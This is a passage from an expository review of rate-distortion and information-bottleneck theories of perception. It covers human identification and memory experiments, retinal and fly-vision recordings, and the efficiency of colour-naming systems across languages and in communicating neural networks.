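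Sims therefore looked for predictions that the fitting could not guarantee, including one about the steepness of generalisation gradients. The rate s at which generalisation falls is also the negative of the slope of the rate-distortion curve, so changing how much information gets through should change the steepness by a predictable amount. In a 1955 experiment, listeners identified consonants in six levels of white noise, from a signal 12 decibels above the noise to one 18 decibels below it. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information rate but leaves the costs of confusion unchanged. The theory then predicts the steepness at each noise level without further fitting, and the measured gradients followed the predictions closely. The data could have contradicted the predictions, so this is better evidence than the nine fits, but it depends on the assumption, which would be wrong if noise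 masks some differences between consonants more than others.

For his other check, Sims treated JPEG as the subject of an identification experiment, with pixels from greyscale photographs of natural scenes as the stimuli and the compressed pixels as the responses. The algorithm's step sizes show which errors it avoids, so the loss function does not have to be inferred. Generalisation between pixel values again fell exponentially with the loss from confusing them. Shepard's explanation can hardly apply to JPEG, which makes no inferences about harmful regions. But JPEG is not an optimal code, since newer formats reach the same quality with smaller files. A system can therefore produce an exponential gradient without reaching the rate-distortion curve.

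Treating perception as a channel also raises a conceptual objection. The loss function compares the true stimulus with the percept, but a perceiver has only the percept, so something outside the perceiver must make the comparison. In a laboratory the experimenter does this by paying for right answers, and over evolutionary time natural selection could do it by eliminating animals that make harmful confusions. These answers preserve the framework, but they move the loss function out of the perceiver's head and into a history that is hard to observe. Rate-distortion theory then resembles a vocabulary for describing perception, which no single experiment can refute, and the testable claims are the particular loss functions researchers choose.

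### Changing what errors cost

If the penalties for errors shape perception, changing them should change the errors. Sims reanalysed an experiment that Kornbrot published in 1978, in which people identified tones of different loudness. They won points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, and the points converted into a cash bonus. In one condition people lost the same number of points for every error, while in the other they lost more for overestimating the loudness than for underestimating it. The loss function that Sims inferred was symmetric in the first condition and clearly asymmetric in the second, and a formal comparison favoured an asymmetric loss function over a symmetric one.

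The experimenter set the direction of the asymmetry, so the result could have failed to appear. But Sims inferred the costs from the responses. A stricter test would have used the table of points to predict the errors. The result also doesn't show whether the listeners' perception changed, because a confusion matrix records only their final answers. They could have heard every tone as before and chosen lower answers when unsure, which theories of decision under uncertainty predict without any limit on information.

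Memory experiments with more than one feature show more directly how people represent what they see. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, review several, including one they ran with Lerch and Sims. People first learned to sort pictures of artificial potted plants, whose leaves varied in width and angle, into categories that depended on only one of these features. In a later memory task, their errors shrank for the relevant feature and grew for the irrelevant one. A limited amount of precision that shifts towards the relevant feature explains both changes. Practice alone might explain the smaller errors, since people get better at seeing what they practise, but it would not explain the larger ones. Psychologists might call this shift selective attention, which in this case is much the same theory.

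In another experiment they describe, a cue told people how likely each dot in a display was to be tested. Errors fell steadily as that probability rose, much as we would expect if people divided their capacity among features by weight. In a third experiment, people were asked only about the colour of objects for the first half, then unexpectedly about their orientation. On that surprise trial, they recalled orientation less precisely, and colour more precisely, than on later trials.

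The surprise trial also fits poorly with the strictest version of the theory, which assigns no bits to a feature that no question has ever concerned. People still remembered orientation, though less precisely. Perhaps they had spare capacity, or they did not expect the questions to stay the same, since in everyday life they seldom do. Both explanations are plausible, but both weaken the prediction that people drop whatever the present task doesn't need.

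### Memory with a fixed capacity

Rate-distortion theory is an alternative to Bayesian models of perception, in which people combine noisy evidence with prior expectations as well as possible. The two often make similar predictions, because both shift uncertain judgements towards common values. But a standard Bayesian model limits performance by assuming a given amount of noise, while a rate-distortion model assumes a given number of bits, so precision falls when there is more to describe.

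Varying the spread of the stimuli can separate the Bayesian model from the rate-distortion model. Suppose leaf widths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, and both models predict an average squared error of 0.8. The Bayesian model predicts this error if its noise has variance 1, and the rate-distortion model predicts it at a rate of about 1.16 bits.

| Standard deviation of the stimuli | Squared error with fixed noise | Squared error with fixed capacity |
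|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 12.8 |

With fixed noise, the error levels off because the evidence about each leaf does not get worse, but with fixed capacity, the error keeps growing. Bates and Jacobs report that people's memory for the plants agreed with the fixed-capacity prediction, though only qualitatively. People also gave more correct answers when leaf widths clustered around a common value than when all widths were equally likely, as expected if their memory codes exploit the distribution.

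Memory also gets worse as the number of objects in a display increases. A Bayesian model can reproduce this by assuming that the noise increases with each added object, but it doesn't explain why the noise should increase. Under a fixed capacity, the decline needs no extra assumption. If six bits encode one Gaussian feature, the squared error is 1/4096 of the feature's variance. If four such features share the six bits equally, each gets 1.5 bits and its squared error is 1/8 of its variance.

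Bates and Jacobs also wanted a model that could start from pictures instead of a list of features chosen by a psychologist. They used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a short, noisy code and then rebuild the image from it. A second network used the code to answer questions, such as whether two pictures showed the same object. The training objective was a sum, with adjustable weights, of the error in the rebuilt image, the information in the code and the errors in the answers. At high capacity the networks rebuilt the potted plants sharply. At low capacity the plants were blurred, and near zero capacity the networks returned almost the same picture every time, the average of the whole set. Bates and Jacobs claim qualitative agreement with people, meaning that the networks' errors change in the same direction as human errors. Many other models that blur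 images when capacity is limited could agree with people in this way too.

Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, ran a more demanding comparison, fixing the loss function beforehand. Colours and orientations lie on a circle, and the loss depended on the cosine of the angle between the true value and the remembered one, so it was small for small errors and largest for opposite values. They then showed how a group of simulated nerve cells could carry out the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Each cell has a preferred stimulus. Its input from the stimulus supplies the term −s·d(x,z), and its own excitability, which rises when it fires, supplies log p(z). The value of s is a gain shared by all the cells, which rises when the group transmits less than its capacity and falls when it transmits more.

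The circuit's capacity C is an average over time, and the cells transmit nothing during the gap between trials. They can therefore exceed C during the delay, while holding something in memory, if the gap is long enough to keep the average within C. The model multiplies the capacity by (delay + gap)/delay and gives the results below for an experiment in which 36 people remembered six colours.

| Delay while remembering | Gap between trials | Rate available during the delay |
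|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 s | 8.5 C |
| 3 s | 7.5 s | 3.5 C |
| 1 s | 1 s | 2 C |
| 3 s | 1 s | 1.3 C |

The model thus predicts that a memory held for three seconds after a long gap can be better than one held for one second after a short gap. The original experimenters had reported this surprising pattern.

The same model accounts for serial dependence, the pull of recent stimuli on current answers. Cells that have just fired are more excitable, which biases the next answer towards them, and the bias grows when little information about the current stimulus gets through. Serial dependence should therefore increase with the delay and decrease with the gap between trials, as it did in data from 55 people. It should also be stronger when people have more to remember, a prediction the researchers believed nobody had tested. In existing data from 90 people, the pull was stronger with three colours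 than with one.

Jakob and Gershman fitted the model to one experiment and ran it on seven other data sets without refitting. They compared it with an earlier model of noisy cells and with two reduced versions of their own, one with constant s and one with constant excitability. For each data set, they estimated the probability that each model was the best account of more participants than any other model. The comparison was inconclusive on the experiment used for fitting, where the version with constant s had the highest probability, 0.41, against 0.23 for the full model. The full model had the highest probability on all seven other data sets, between 0.66 and 1.00.

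This is the best quantitative evidence among the memory studies, because the loss function was not adjusted to fit each new result. However, the cosine is a convenient formula that was not derived from what the participants stood to gain or lose. The reduced versions differ from the full model in how the circuit adapts from trial to trial, so their poorer performance is more direct evidence for the adaptation than for optimality. The mechanism also only shifts answers towards recent stimuli, whereas some studies have found that answers shift away from a previous stimulus that was very different from the current one. Jakob and Gershman leave open how real cells would measure their own information rate, and they tested the model only on a narrow family of visual tasks.

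They also looked for the volume control in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a memory task. Memory errors tended to be smaller in sessions where the cells had a higher estimated s, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). The monkeys were also more accurate after a trial with an unusually large error. The model predicts this if the circuit turns up the volume after transmitting too little information, but the same thing would happen if the monkeys simply tried harder after a mistake.

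### What learners merge and what it costs them later

In these memory experiments, people mostly knew what the experimenter would ask. Learning is harder because people have to find out what matters while they form their representation. Reinforcement learning, a theory in which a learner adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward, gives limited insight into how people apply what they learn to new situations. In *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (*Nature Communications*), Fang and Sims (2025) proposed adding an efficient-coding principle, so that the learner seeks reward using the simplest representation that will earn it.

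Suppose four equally common symbols appear on a screen, two calling for a left press and two for a right press. A learner that stores each symbol separately needs 2 bits. One that merges symbols calling for the same press needs only 1 bit and earns just as much reward. If pressing a new button is then rewarded for one of the merged symbols, the second learner will expect the same for the other without having tried it. Compression therefore produces generalisation as a by-product. Fang and Sims tested human generalisation in two experiments. Models with the efficient-coding principle reached human levels of generalisation, while conventional reinforcement-learning models fell short.

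In such tasks, the experimenter's rewards determine the loss function, which leaves less to fit afterwards than in the identification studies. Limited memory is one possible explanation for merging symbols, but a learner with unlimited memory will also transfer lessons between two symbols if they suspect that the symbols share a hidden cause.

Representing different stimuli as the same helps only while they require the same response. *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* (Whitefield and Summerfield, 2025) examined flexibility with an extra-dimensional shift task, in which people learn to respond to one feature of the stimuli, such as shape, and then have to switch to another, such as colour. Some participants trained for longer before the shift, on the assumption that representations become more compressed with training. Longer training made both people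 and neural networks less flexible after the shift. Networks with more compressed representations had to reorganise them more to learn the new rule.

Whitefield and Summerfield also ran an experiment that would be impossible with people. They added a second training signal that rewarded the network for reconstructing its input. The added signal preserved more independent dimensions in the representation and reduced the harm to flexibility. In rate-distortion terms, it changed the loss function so that features with no current use were still worth encoding with some bits.

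The causal chain is better established for the networks than for people. In people, the experimenters varied the length of training, and long training also builds habits and confidence in the old rule, either of which could slow a change. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports a more direct link. Participants first trained on a task that depended either on one feature or on an exclusive-or combination of two, where neither feature could be ignored. They later learned a rule with exceptions. Presenting simple cases before complex ones raised the share who found the rule-plus-exceptions strategy from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature training, but only from 51.4% to 73.4% after exclusive-or training. The experimenters also used reaction times during the first training to estimate how much attention each person gave to each feature, as a proxy for compression. This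 proxy predicted how much the person later gained from the simple-to-complex ordering. The measure is indirect, but it varies between individuals and the experimenters took it before the outcome.

### People and vision models

Artificial networks make a useful comparison because researchers can change their training and inspect their internal workings. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared about 168,000 trials by human observers with the responses of 18 vision networks. The people and networks sorted images into the same 16 categories, with the images degraded in 12 ways, such as blur, noise or lower contrast, at several strengths. For each system and condition, the researchers inferred a table of costs from the confusion matrix, then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to trace the rate-distortion curve that those costs imply.

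They summarised each curve by its slope, its curvature and the area under it, which they treated as a measure of overall efficiency. A shallow, nearly straight curve means that accuracy declines gradually as the system loses information, while a sharply bent one means that accuracy stays high for a while and then drops sharply.

Most families of network had steeper and more sharply curved trade-offs than people. Curvature was highest in networks that judge an image by small local patches, at nearly 29 times the human figure, while several other families had 1.3 to 2.2 times the human figure. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was about as accurate as people but still had a larger slope and curvature, so accuracy alone does not explain the gap. Vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, were the only family whose curvature could not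 be distinguished from the human figure. They also departed furthest from the exponential gradient, so a network can resemble people on one of these measures but not on another.

Training the networks on distorted images brought their curves closer to human ones but lowered their accuracy and efficiency. Training on many kinds of noise made them more accurate than people and slightly more efficient by the study's measure, and pushed their curvature below the human level. The noise-trained networks also fitted the exponential gradient better than people did, with an error of 0.004 compared with 0.008.

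Caglar and colleagues describe the human pattern as near-optimal, but their method cannot show this, because it builds each system's curve from costs inferred from that system's own mistakes and sets no common standard that a system could fail to meet. The results do support the more modest claim that people and networks of equal accuracy make different patterns of errors. An untrained network had about 19,000 times the human curvature, so the measure does separate learned behaviour from arbitrary behaviour. Pairs of categories with higher inferred costs of confusion also tended to lie further apart in the networks' internal representations. This relationship was positive in all 15 networks tested but very weak, with a typical correlation of 0.08 in the next-to-last layer.

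### When the loss function comes from the behaviour

The human evidence varies in strength mainly because only some studies obtained their loss functions independently of the participants' errors.

| Evidence | Source of the loss function | Result that would have counted against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sims, nine kinds of stimulus | Estimated from the same confusions | Almost none |
| Caglar and colleagues, people and networks | Estimated separately for each system | Almost none for optimality; equal curves would have removed the difference between people and networks |
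| Sims, absolute identification | Right-or-wrong feedback, later replaced by a flexible function | Excess rate, which he found with the first function |
| Sims, consonants in noise | Assumed to stay the same across noise levels | Gradients with the wrong steepness |
| Sims, loudness with payoffs | Estimated, with the direction set by the payoffs | Symmetric costs despite lopsided payoffs |
| Bates and Jacobs, leaf width and angle | Relevant feature set by the category task | Equal errors along both features |
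| Jakob and Gershman, working memory | Cosine formula chosen beforehand | A better showing by the reduced models on new data |

The studies in the lower half of the table show that people shift precision towards what a task rewards, but not that they reach the optimum. A person could shift precision in the right direction and still use twice as many bits as necessary. Of the studies here, only the absolute-identification analysis measured such an excess against a loss function suggested by the task, and it found one.

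The person with the eight hues could provide a sharper test. Their responses carry 1.63 bits, and if the experimenter divides the circle into four warm and four cool hues, about 10% of the responses fall in the wrong half. Suppose the experimenter now pays only for responses in the correct half. Identifying the correct half takes 1 bit, so an efficient person with the same capacity should make no errors across the boundary, even if that means confusing hues within each half. If someone kept confusing neighbouring hues across the boundary at the old rate, after plenty of practice and with real money at stake, they would clearly not be using their capacity optimally for the task.

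People carry old compressed representations into new tasks, so a defender of the theory may well be right to reply that the visual system is tuned to a loss function formed over a lifetime, which payments in a single experimental session can't override. But this is an explanation only if that loss function can be estimated in one task and then used, without adjustment, to predict errors in another.

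## Recordings from nerve cells in the eye and early visual system

Psychologists have to infer a person's representation from the person's answers, and they often infer the loss function from the same answers. Recordings from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, avoid both problems. The retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, send visual information to the brain as brief electrical pulses, or spikes, so researchers can record Z directly. They also generate the stimulus, so they know the statistics of X. They still have to choose the relevance variable, Y, and one well-developed choice is the future of the stimulus.

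Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013) argued for this choice in *Predictive information in a sensory population*. An animal acts after it sees, so information about the past is useful to it only if it helps predict the future. It is hard to guess which features of the world a salamander values, but every valuable bit must be predictive, and predictive bits are a tiny fraction of what the eye can collect. This argument justifies the choice of Y without relying on the recordings. But it can only rule bits out, because some predictable things, such as the drift of a cloud's shadow, may be worthless to a salamander.

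### A bound for a moving bar

Palmer and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2015, placed a piece of salamander retina on a dense array of electrodes and showed it a dark bar moving on a grey screen. The bar moved like a weight on a spring in a thick liquid, knocked about by random kicks. Sixty times a second, a computer updated its position x and velocity v:

next x = x + v·Δ

next v = (1 − Γ·Δ)·v − ω²·x·Δ + random kick

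Here Δ is 1/60 of a second, Γ is the strength of the damping and ω sets the stiffness of the spring. Under these rules, the current position and velocity contain all the information the past has about the future. Both are Gaussian, so the bottleneck problem has an exact solution. X is the current position and velocity, and Y is the same pair one frame later. Z is the pattern of spikes in one frame, which for five cells is a string of five ones and zeros.

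Information about the bar's position can be more useful for prediction than information about its velocity. Palmer and colleagues compared two codes that each keep 0.42 bits about the past. The code that uses more of those bits for position has 0.40 bits about the next frame, while the one that uses more for velocity has only 0.18. With the constants they used, damping removes a third of the velocity in each frame, and the bar typically moves by only about a sixth of the spread of its positions, so its present position is the better guide. *Optimal prediction with resource constraints using the information bottleneck* likewise reports that the optimal predictive encoder generally favours position.

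To measure what cells convey about the future, an experiment has to repeat the same future after many different pasts. Repeating a film clip instead shows how consistently cells respond to what they have just seen. Palmer and colleagues generated a trajectory of 10 million steps, found groups of stretches that ended in the same two positions, and joined every stretch in a group to the same continuation. This produced 30 futures, each with 100 different pasts. If the spikes before the join differ systematically from one future to another, the cells carry information about what comes next.

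In the 2013 version of the paper, one group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. The bound at that rate is 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of it. As the researchers looked further ahead, the group's predictive information fell at the rate the theory allows. Each of the 53 recorded cells belonged to at least one group that came close to the bound.

The error margin is wide enough that a much simpler eye could produce a similar result. The recorded cells were most informative about the bar's position some 80 milliseconds earlier. A rough calculation from the bar's equations suggests that cells that encoded only this old position, at the same rate, would still carry about 0.07 bits about the next frame, because the bar moves smoothly. That is roughly 70% of the limit, which is within the error margin for the five-cell group.

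The choice of groups also weakens the evidence. Each cell belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, and since the estimates are noisy, some groups would probably appear close to the bound by luck. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that not every group is close to it. They argue, reasonably, that brain cells further along would not read from random groups, but they did not identify the groups those cells do read. Selecting groups on half of the data and measuring their efficiency on the other half would remove the effect of luck.

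The brain receives only the retina's output, not the bar itself, so Palmer and colleagues also took the retina's future activity as Y. They played a 19-second film of fish 102 times and measured how well the spikes in one frame predicted later spikes. Larger groups of cells carried predictive information for hundreds of milliseconds. This information vanished within a few frames when the retina was shown a randomly flickering checkerboard, so the predictability came from the scene rather than the retina's internal rhythms.

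They then asked how much of this information a single brain cell could pass on by either firing or staying silent. Four input cells have 16 possible spike patterns, which can be sorted into "fire" and "stay silent" in 65,536 ways. The best rule for each group kept 82% of the predictive information on average. Rules that kept more of it also carried more information about the film, although the calculation never used the film. A brain could therefore discover useful features of the world by learning to predict its own inputs. But the study only calculated what these downstream cells could do and did not record any.

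The result also depends on the stimulus. Chen, Chen and Chan (2017), in *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information*, showed bullfrog retinas flashes of light at irregular intervals. They used two types of sequence with the same average interval, spread and correlation time. One type had a hidden variable, the speed at which the intervals were changing, that carried over from one flash to the next. The other type had no hidden variable. The spikes were most informative about an interval still to come only when the sequence had the hidden variable and was regular enough. Prediction was also very weak when the average interval was longer than about 200 to 250 milliseconds.

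### Evasive flight in flies

For the salamander, the link between prediction and behaviour is only an assumption. Wang, Segev and colleagues (2021), in *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system*, started from a behaviour that seems to require prediction. A fruit fly that spots a threat can complete an evasive turn in 40 milliseconds, but its motion-sensing cells lag by about 30, so it can't use vision to correct the turn in time. Its halteres, small organs that work like gyroscopes, sense rotations only up to about 2,500 degrees per second, while evasive turns reach 5,300. However, how a turn begins constrains how it continues, so a signal about the fly's initial rotation could be used to predict the rest.

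These cells form the vertical system (VS) network, which has ten cells on each side of the head and responds when the whole scene rotates around the fly. Wang and colleagues simulated the network because recording from all of it in a freely flying insect is not feasible. They modeled the blowfly's network using parameters from earlier experiments on real cells, and drove the model with 65 recorded escapes by fruit flies. They set each escape in 10,000 surroundings assembled at random from natural photographs.

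They treated the current entering the network as X, its output voltage as Z, and used two relevance variables: the input current 10 milliseconds later and the fly's present rotation. The network carried 3.49 of a possible 3.59 bits, or 97.2%, about the later current. This depended on gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between the output ends of neighbouring cells. Adding them roughly doubled the predictive information but raised the information about present rotation by only about 10%. Without these connections, the same cells fall well short of the limit, which helps to show that the test could have failed.

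When Y was the fly's future rotation, six of the network's twenty cells kept nearly all of the information that the full network had about it. These six, neighbouring cells 5 to 7 on each side, are the only ones that connect to the centre that controls the neck muscles. They lost some information about the network's own future input, which is the kind of compression the information bottleneck predicts when future rotation is the relevant variable. However, all 120 possible sets of three cells did about equally well, and cells 1 to 3 were more efficient than the set the fly uses. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't explain this wiring, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the fly may use cells 5 to 7 because they are closer to the neck centre.

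The predictive signal removed nearly half of the uncertainty about the later rotation. It separated some similar directions of turn, such as 56 and 67 degrees, but confused very different ones, such as 19 and 270 degrees. The network's input has the same weakness, so compression did not cause the confusion. Such a signal could fine-tune a turn whose general direction the fly already knows from other senses. Wang and colleagues propose that it reaches the wing muscles through the halteres, but the study did not test whether flies use it.

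The precision of the 97.2% figure also comes partly from the method. The researchers estimated the information with a formula that has an adjustable setting, which they chose using upper limits from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, so the estimate and the limit are not fully independent. The model also combines escapes from one species with cells from another species about four times its size.

### Compressing the present or predicting the future

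An older theory holds that the retina's job is to compress the present image. In the traditional version, as Doi and Lewicki (2014) describe it in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, the first stage of vision encodes the raw signal efficiently by removing redundancy. They add that a noisy system should keep some redundancy as protection, and they calculate the best amount for the retina. Real retinas are quite redundant. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, reconstructions of a moving bar from ganglion cells soon stopped improving as the experimenters added cells, because each new cell mostly repeated the others. This redundancy would not move the retina away from the bottleneck bound, because repeated information adds spikes without raising the rate I(X;Z).

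Despite its name, predictive coding is a compression theory. A retina that used it would subtract whatever the brain could already expect and transmit only what was surprising. *Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina* (2015) describes efficiently representing predictive information as nearly the opposite.

Suppose a scene has two Gaussian features, each with variance 1. One is steady, with a correlation of 0.9 between its values at successive moments, and the other flickers, with a correlation of 0.3. An error in a feature's current value affects the forecast in proportion to the square of that correlation, so the weight is 0.81 for the steady feature and 0.09 for the flickering one. The part of each feature that its previous value doesn't predict has a variance of 0.19 for the steady feature and 0.91 for the flickering one. With squared error as the loss, the rule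 for dividing capacity among features gives three different codes.

| What the code transmits | Steady feature, 1-bit budget | Flickering feature, 1-bit budget | Steady feature, 3-bit budget | Flickering feature, 3-bit budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present scene | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What predicts the next moment | 1 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.71 |
| What the last moment did not predict | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 2.07 |

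Experiments that mix steady and flickering features could thus tell the theories apart, particularly when capacity is limited. The single bar is a poor test because a code for its present position is close to the best predictor.

Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, set up the comparison differently. They built a network of 400 simulated spiking cells and trained 14 copies of it on films of natural scenes. One copy learned to reconstruct the current frame, and the others learned to predict the frame 8 to 128 milliseconds ahead. The copies were otherwise identical, including a penalty on the energy their connections would use. The researchers then tested how well each copy's activity could account for published recordings from the ganglion cells of macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders.

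In all five data sets, the network trained to predict matched the real cells better than the network trained on the present. The match improved as the network predicted further ahead, and was best at 56 to 128 milliseconds, depending on the data set. Most individual cells showed the advantage. The predictive network also developed counterparts of the four main types of primate ganglion cell, whereas the other network lacked the two with large receptive fields (the areas of the image to which a cell responds). About 16% of the predictive network's active cells, and almost none of the other network's, responded when a flash was missing from a regular series, as some salamander and mouse cells do.

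The comparison was fair to the losing network in at least one respect, because Taylor and colleagues set the image size for the simulated cells to suit that network, which was trained on the present. But it represents only one version of the compression theory. They acknowledge that some earlier compression models reproduce the even spacing of receptive fields across the retina better than theirs does, and that other compression objectives remain untested in networks that use spikes. They also suggest trying an objective that combines the two aims.

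Taylor and colleagues also did not measure how close real cells come to a bound, since they limited energy instead of bits and did not calculate an optimum for those cells. Their result supports the view that prediction shaped the retina, but it doesn't show that the retina predicts as well as it could. The salamander recordings compare real cells with an exact limit but can't show that the cells' purpose is prediction. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, review many theories of what motion-sensing circuits optimise and conclude that none has dominated. A circuit can be close to optimal under several theories at once when the variables they favour are correlated.

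The bound is even harder to compute for natural scenes. Palmer and colleagues could compute theirs because they had written the equations for the bar's motion, but no such equations exist for a pond full of fish. The films in Taylor's animal data were simpler than natural scenes because the experimenters made them by shifting still photographs along recorded gaze movements, so nothing in the scenes moved by itself. *Coarse-graining retinal responses to reveal predictive information* applies an approximate form of the bottleneck to 93 salamander cells responding to natural films, using the cells' future activity as Y. It describes prediction by groups of more than ten cells, and prediction of complex stimuli, as not well understood.

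## Comparisons of colour words across languages

A word is a compressed code for something a speaker perceives. Someone who calls a leaf "green" does not say which of the many distinguishable greens it is. Languages compress differently. English has separate words for hand and arm, while some other languages use one word for both. Vocabularies are a good test of the information bottleneck because many communities have each developed a code for much the same inputs.

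Colour has the best data, thanks to the World Color Survey. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, the survey covered 110 unwritten languages of pre-industrial societies, with about 24 speakers of each. The speakers named 330 coloured chips, one at a time, in a fixed random order. The chips form a grid in which hue varies by column and lightness by row. Since everyone named the same chips, researchers can calculate how often speakers of each language used each word for each chip, and compare the languages directly.

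### A speaker, a listener and a bound

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) models naming as a message from a speaker to a listener. The speaker perceives a colour chip imprecisely, so the input X is a belief about colour, a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the chip. The representation Z is the word, and the relevance variable Y is the colour itself, distributed according to the speaker's belief. The listener hears the word and averages the beliefs that could have led the speaker to choose it, weighting each by how likely it is given the word. The rate I(X;Z) measures how complex the vocabulary is, and the relevant information I(Z;Y) measures how much a word conveys about the colour.

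The width of the spread comes from CIELAB, a standard map of colour on which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. Zaslavsky and colleagues used a standard deviation of 8 units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. Because the map does not depend on the naming data, the choice of Y has more independent support than most of the loss functions in the identification experiments had. The model also needs a distribution of need, which is how often speakers have to talk about each colour. The researchers inferred this from the naming data, so it has less independent support.

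The bound comes from solving the bottleneck equations for many values of β, the weight on relevant information. Each solution is a hypothetical language. When β is 1 or less, the best language has one word for everything. Just above 1, the best language starts to make distinctions. The beliefs produced by a red chip and a blue chip barely overlap, so a vocabulary that separates them conveys almost one bit about colour for each bit of rate.

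### How close languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted each language with the β at which it falls least short of the optimum, and every value was only slightly above 1. In a shorter paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), they estimated need from some of the languages, tested it on the rest, and reported an average shortfall of 0.18 bits. An older measure of efficiency, which counts colour terms instead of bits, gave an average shortfall of 0.70 bits.

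The optimal languages also resembled the real ones. The average dissimilarity between them, where 0 means identical, was 0.18 for the bottleneck and 0.47 for the older measure. The bottleneck fits better partly because it predicts soft boundaries between colours, while the older measure predicts sharp ones, and speakers do disagree about colours near a boundary. As β rises, new categories appear one after another, roughly in the order that the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Languages with three colour terms are an exception, because the optimal three-term system differs from those people use.

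To check whether almost any vocabulary would come this close to the bound, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting its whole naming system along the hue axis of the grid. The chips are unevenly spaced in CIELAB, so a shifted boundary can fall in a less suitable place. Of the real languages, 93% achieved a better trade-off than all of their variants. If the position of the boundaries made no difference, only about one language in 40 would beat all its variants by chance.

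Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, compared human colour-naming systems with artificial ones. They built 800 artificial systems by picking between three and ten colour chips at random as the centres of categories. The probability of using a word for a chip fell with the squared distance between the chip and the centre of the word's category. They kept only systems with rates in the range of the surveyed languages, 0.84 to 2.65 bits. All of these systems lay close to the bound, and they tended to be more efficient than the human languages, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey.

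Some of the human shortfall may be noise, since the data combine speakers who disagree. Even so, a vocabulary can evidently come close to the bound just by dividing colour space into compact regions with soft edges. Vocabularies can fail the test, as the shifted variants show, but passing it is not unique to human languages.

### Containers and animals

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) applied the same model to household containers. Speakers of Dutch and French named 192 pictures of bottles, boxes, tubes and other containers. No standard map of containers exists, so the beliefs X came from a separate task in which 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles by similarity.

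| Naming system | Shortfall from the bound (bits) | Dissimilarity to the optimal system |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, monolingual speakers | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dutch, shuffled (average of 10,000) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| French, monolingual speakers | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| French, shuffled (average of 10,000) | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Dutch and French both did better than all 10,000 of their shuffled versions. But shuffling reassigns the names to containers at random, so one word might cover a jar, a crate and a toothpaste tube. Any vocabulary that groups similar things would do better than that. The two languages are also related and have similar container names, so they are nearly one case instead of two.

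Zaslavsky and colleagues had no detailed naming data for animals. They derived a series of optimal vocabularies from 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 kinds of animal, and compared the series with a sequence that the anthropologist Cecil Brown had proposed from 144 languages. In Brown's sequence, words for fish, bird and snake come first, followed by mammals and by a category for worms and insects. The optimal series separated fish first, then worms and insects, and only then birds from mammals. It never produced a category for snakes. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the features reflect a Western view of animals, which is plausible, but the agreement is loose. Later studies found near-optimal systems of pronouns and of grammatical markers for number, tense and evidentiality (how the speaker knows something), according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal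 Model?* (2026).

### Networks that develop colour words

No speaker calculates mutual information, so the bound does not explain how a language gets near it. Simulations can test possible mechanisms. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. One network saw a chip and sent a single word from a list of 1,024. The other received the word and chose between that chip and a second one. The only training signal was whether it chose correctly.

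The list was long enough to give each of the 330 chips its own word. The networks instead developed vocabularies within about the same range of complexity as human languages, and just as near the bound, even though simpler vocabularies made them lose some rounds of the game. The researchers showed this by using a clustering algorithm to build vocabularies that never failed.

| Difficulty of the game | Lowest rate found with no failures (bits) | Rate of the best networks (bits) | Success of the best networks |
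|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (the two chips could be quite similar) | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| Medium | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8% |
| Easy (the two chips were always very different) | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the compression to the discrete channel. When they let the networks exchange smoother, more continuous signals during training, the vocabularies became more complex and eventually inefficient. Larger speaker networks produced simpler vocabularies, but only when the signals were discrete. This suggests that sending information through discrete symbols is hard to learn, and that more capable networks learn to send less. Training did not penalize the networks for using too many bits, so the pressure to compress came from the way they had to communicate. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* likewise reports near-optimal vocabularies in simple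 agents that learn from reward.

The networks' vocabularies were efficient but not always human-like. Carlsson and colleagues tested whether passing a language from one generation to the next would make them more human-like. In their simulation, a new speaker network learned from 300 examples of how its predecessor named colours. It then played a game with a listener network, which had to guess which colour chip the speaker was naming and received a larger reward the closer its guess was. The speaker then produced examples for the next generation. The researchers also ran the simulation with each part removed in turn.

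- With both learning and communication, the vocabularies had a median shortfall of 0.07 bits and stayed within the human range of complexity.
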